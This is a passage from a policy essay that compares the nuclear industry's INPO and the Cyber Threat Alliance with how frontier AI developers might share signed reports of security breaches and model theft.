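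*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked when its members were 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO reviewed each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one review. The team spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two writing up the review.

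INPO named sites in some of its material, but it left out the source site's name when it posted lessons for other plants on a private website. As with aviation's pooled data, engineers could learn from a mistake without knowing who had made it. A reader at another site had up to 65 possible sites to consider. Three clues like those in the earlier example would identify the right one with 59% probability, compared with 96% for an FMF member.

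Once a year, however, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed each site's name and grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 10 to 15% of sites received a 3 or 4, and an executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the sites with the top grade.

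Two outside bodies gave the grades financial and legal weight. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, could read the ratings at INPO's office but not take copies, and it charged better-rated sites less. It required every plant it insured to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left INPO. INPO kept the grades from the public but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems at particular plants.

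The regulator's role was clearest at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The regulator then ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had gone on for years, but it seems to have worked only after the regulator closed the plant.

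The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped the industry improve, citing more efficient plants and far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so these trends don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as not rigorous or sceptical enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

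### Why the nuclear model transfers poorly

Nuclear operators rarely compete for customers. In 1979 most utilities were the only supplier in their area, so a household couldn't switch suppliers if the local plant received a 4. Some plants now sell power in wholesale markets, but buyers there choose mainly on price. In the repeated-game example, an operator would gain almost nothing by exploiting a report, so even a weak threat would deter it. An AI developer could gain a large contract.

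The oil industry is a closer comparison. The commission wanted oil companies to set up a similar body but saw obstacles. Oil companies' technology varies more, so an inspector might see something a competitor would like to copy, and executives would want assurance that joint safety work wouldn't lead to antitrust claims. Both problems apply to AI developers. A reviewer on loan from Google who inspected Anthropic's model storage might learn the size of an unreleased model and which chips Anthropic had used to train it.

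A developer that signs a report has decided for itself what to disclose, and its rivals can't tell what it has left out. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams to inspect plants, so its grades don't depend on plants volunteering bad news. The Frontier Model Forum would need some kind of inspection to do the same. Outside reviewers could solve part of the problem, as OpenAI showed after the Hugging Face break-in by letting independent researchers work on its premises.

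### Rival security vendors that sign their data

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) is a better test of whether competitors will put their names on what they share, because its members sell security products, often to the same customers. Unit 42's *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* recounts that Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started it in 2014 with a handshake agreement. It became a non-profit in 2017, and Daniel (2025) reported about 35 active members in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*. The alliance was still growing in September 2026, when Ikusi (2026), a company focused on Mexico and Latin America, announced that it had joined as an affiliate.

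Members must now contribute every week to take part. An early scoring rule, reported by Computerworld, required each member to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A member earned five points for each trace of an attack the alliance had not seen before, and ten more for each piece of context, such as the group suspected of the attack. It could reach the minimum with 2,000 new network addresses and no context, or with 286 addresses that each came with three pieces of context, so the rule strongly rewarded context. The Hans India (2017) reported that the alliance also planned to give members more access according to the value and volume of what they shared.

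Jenkins writes in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that the Cyber Threat Alliance's scoring also rewards speed, and that the alliance tags each contribution with the submitter's name, so members have to stand by what they send. FS-ISAC, by contrast, leaves the source's name out of its alerts. The alliance can expel members that don't contribute, but Daniel, who leads it, told SC Media when it had 26 members that it had never had to. The threat of expulsion may have worked, or the minimum contribution may have been easy to meet.

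Members shared more than 3.5 million indicators a month when Jenkins wrote. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* (2023) puts the figure at about 11 million a month, with an average of three pieces of context for each indicator. Split equally among 35 members, that would be roughly 72,000 indicators a week from each. But one member, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand a week, according to Brown's *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (2026), so a few large vendors probably supply most of the data. Much of it seems useful. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* reported that in the alliance's early years, many members found that 40 to 50% of the shared data was new to them.

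Members also share research with one another, usually 24 to 72 hours before publishing it, so that all of them can protect their customers first. More than 215 reports and blog posts had gone through this process when Jenkins wrote. A rival could publish the findings first and take the credit, but Jenkins reports that members usually help with one another's publications. The repeated-game example helps explain why. Everyone would see who had published first, so the rival would almost certainly be detected, and it would gain a day or two of publicity.

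Sharing can help even when members have found nothing. During the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, security companies assumed that the malware was spreading by email. None of the alliance's then 14 members had seen such an email, so they looked for another route and found that it spread through a flaw in Windows. Daniel estimated that this saved 24 to 72 hours, while Palo Alto Networks estimated 24 to 48 hours per member. Both have an interest in the alliance's reputation, as do most of those who have written about it.

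### The victims stay unnamed

The Cyber Threat Alliance names its sources but not the organisations that were attacked. Jenkins writes that it discourages members from sharing details about victims. Members may describe an attacker's intended target, but the example Daniel gave Computerworld was a description "at least at a broad industry level". Describing the target as "a frontier AI developer" would narrow it to about six companies, compared with thousands for "a bank".

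A vendor also looks observant when it signs a report about an attack on one of its customers, but an FMF member does not when it signs a report about its own break-in. The alliance is therefore strong evidence that rivals will sign reports about what they have detected, but much weaker evidence that they will sign reports about their own security failures.

Palo Alto Networks says the alliance gives members a way to coordinate when one finds a vulnerability in another's security software. This practice is closer to what an FMF member would have to do. Amazon was in a similar position when it got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and Fable 5's developer could have used such a process to agree on a deadline for a fix and on who would tell the government.

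The scoring system also wouldn't suit reports of break-ins. The invented report contains two addresses and one malware fingerprint. With five pieces of context for each, it would earn 165 points under the early rule, less than 2% of one day's minimum. Security vendors can meet a quota because they watch thousands of customers' networks, but in a good year a developer has no break-ins to report.

### The same conditions among six AI developers

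| Condition | INPO | Cyber Threat Alliance | The six AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong: one accident threatens every plant | Weak, but each vendor sees only part of the threat | Mixed: a disaster could bring rules for all, but a rival can gain from a smaller incident |
| Enforcer | Regulator and insurer | Expulsion under the bylaws | None known |
| Reciprocity | Every plant undergoes reviews and lends staff | Required contributions | Voluntary |
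| Limits on use | Grades stay with executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator | Members may build the data into products; no talk of prices or product plans | Safety and security only |

It is hard for companies to judge before a disaster whether they share a fate. In June 2026 the government's order took only Anthropic's models offline, and customers could turn to its rivals. A member that watched this would have little reason to think that another member's trouble would also harm it. But the nuclear industry was also fragmented until the accident at Three Mile Island. The theft and misuse of a frontier model might unite AI developers in the same way, but too late to prevent that theft.

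The FMF hasn't said what happens to a member that breaks its rules. Insurers could press developers to share threat data by charging participants less, but Anthropic has warned that insurance might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Large customers could also apply pressure. Daniel told SC Media that companies choosing a security supplier should ask how well it works with others. A bank could ask an AI developer the same question, as long as it asked whether the developer contributed to the exchange and not whether it had been broken into.

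The Frontier Model Forum could require every member to sign a statement each quarter saying whether it had found an intruder in its model storage, had found none, or was still investigating. A member that stayed silent, which is now the easiest choice, would then be breaking a rule. A member could still lie, and without inspections the others would find out only if the break-in became known some other way. The statements would also create a dated record that shareholders' lawyers could request.

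The alliance's approach to limiting use is harder for AI developers to copy. Daniel (2025) argues in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that a security company's advantage comes mainly from how it analyses and uses information, not from raw data. Vendors can therefore share an attacker's address and still compete over who blocks it best. AI developers could treat addresses and fingerprints the same way. But a rival can use a signed account of a break-in to win customers without doing any better analysis.
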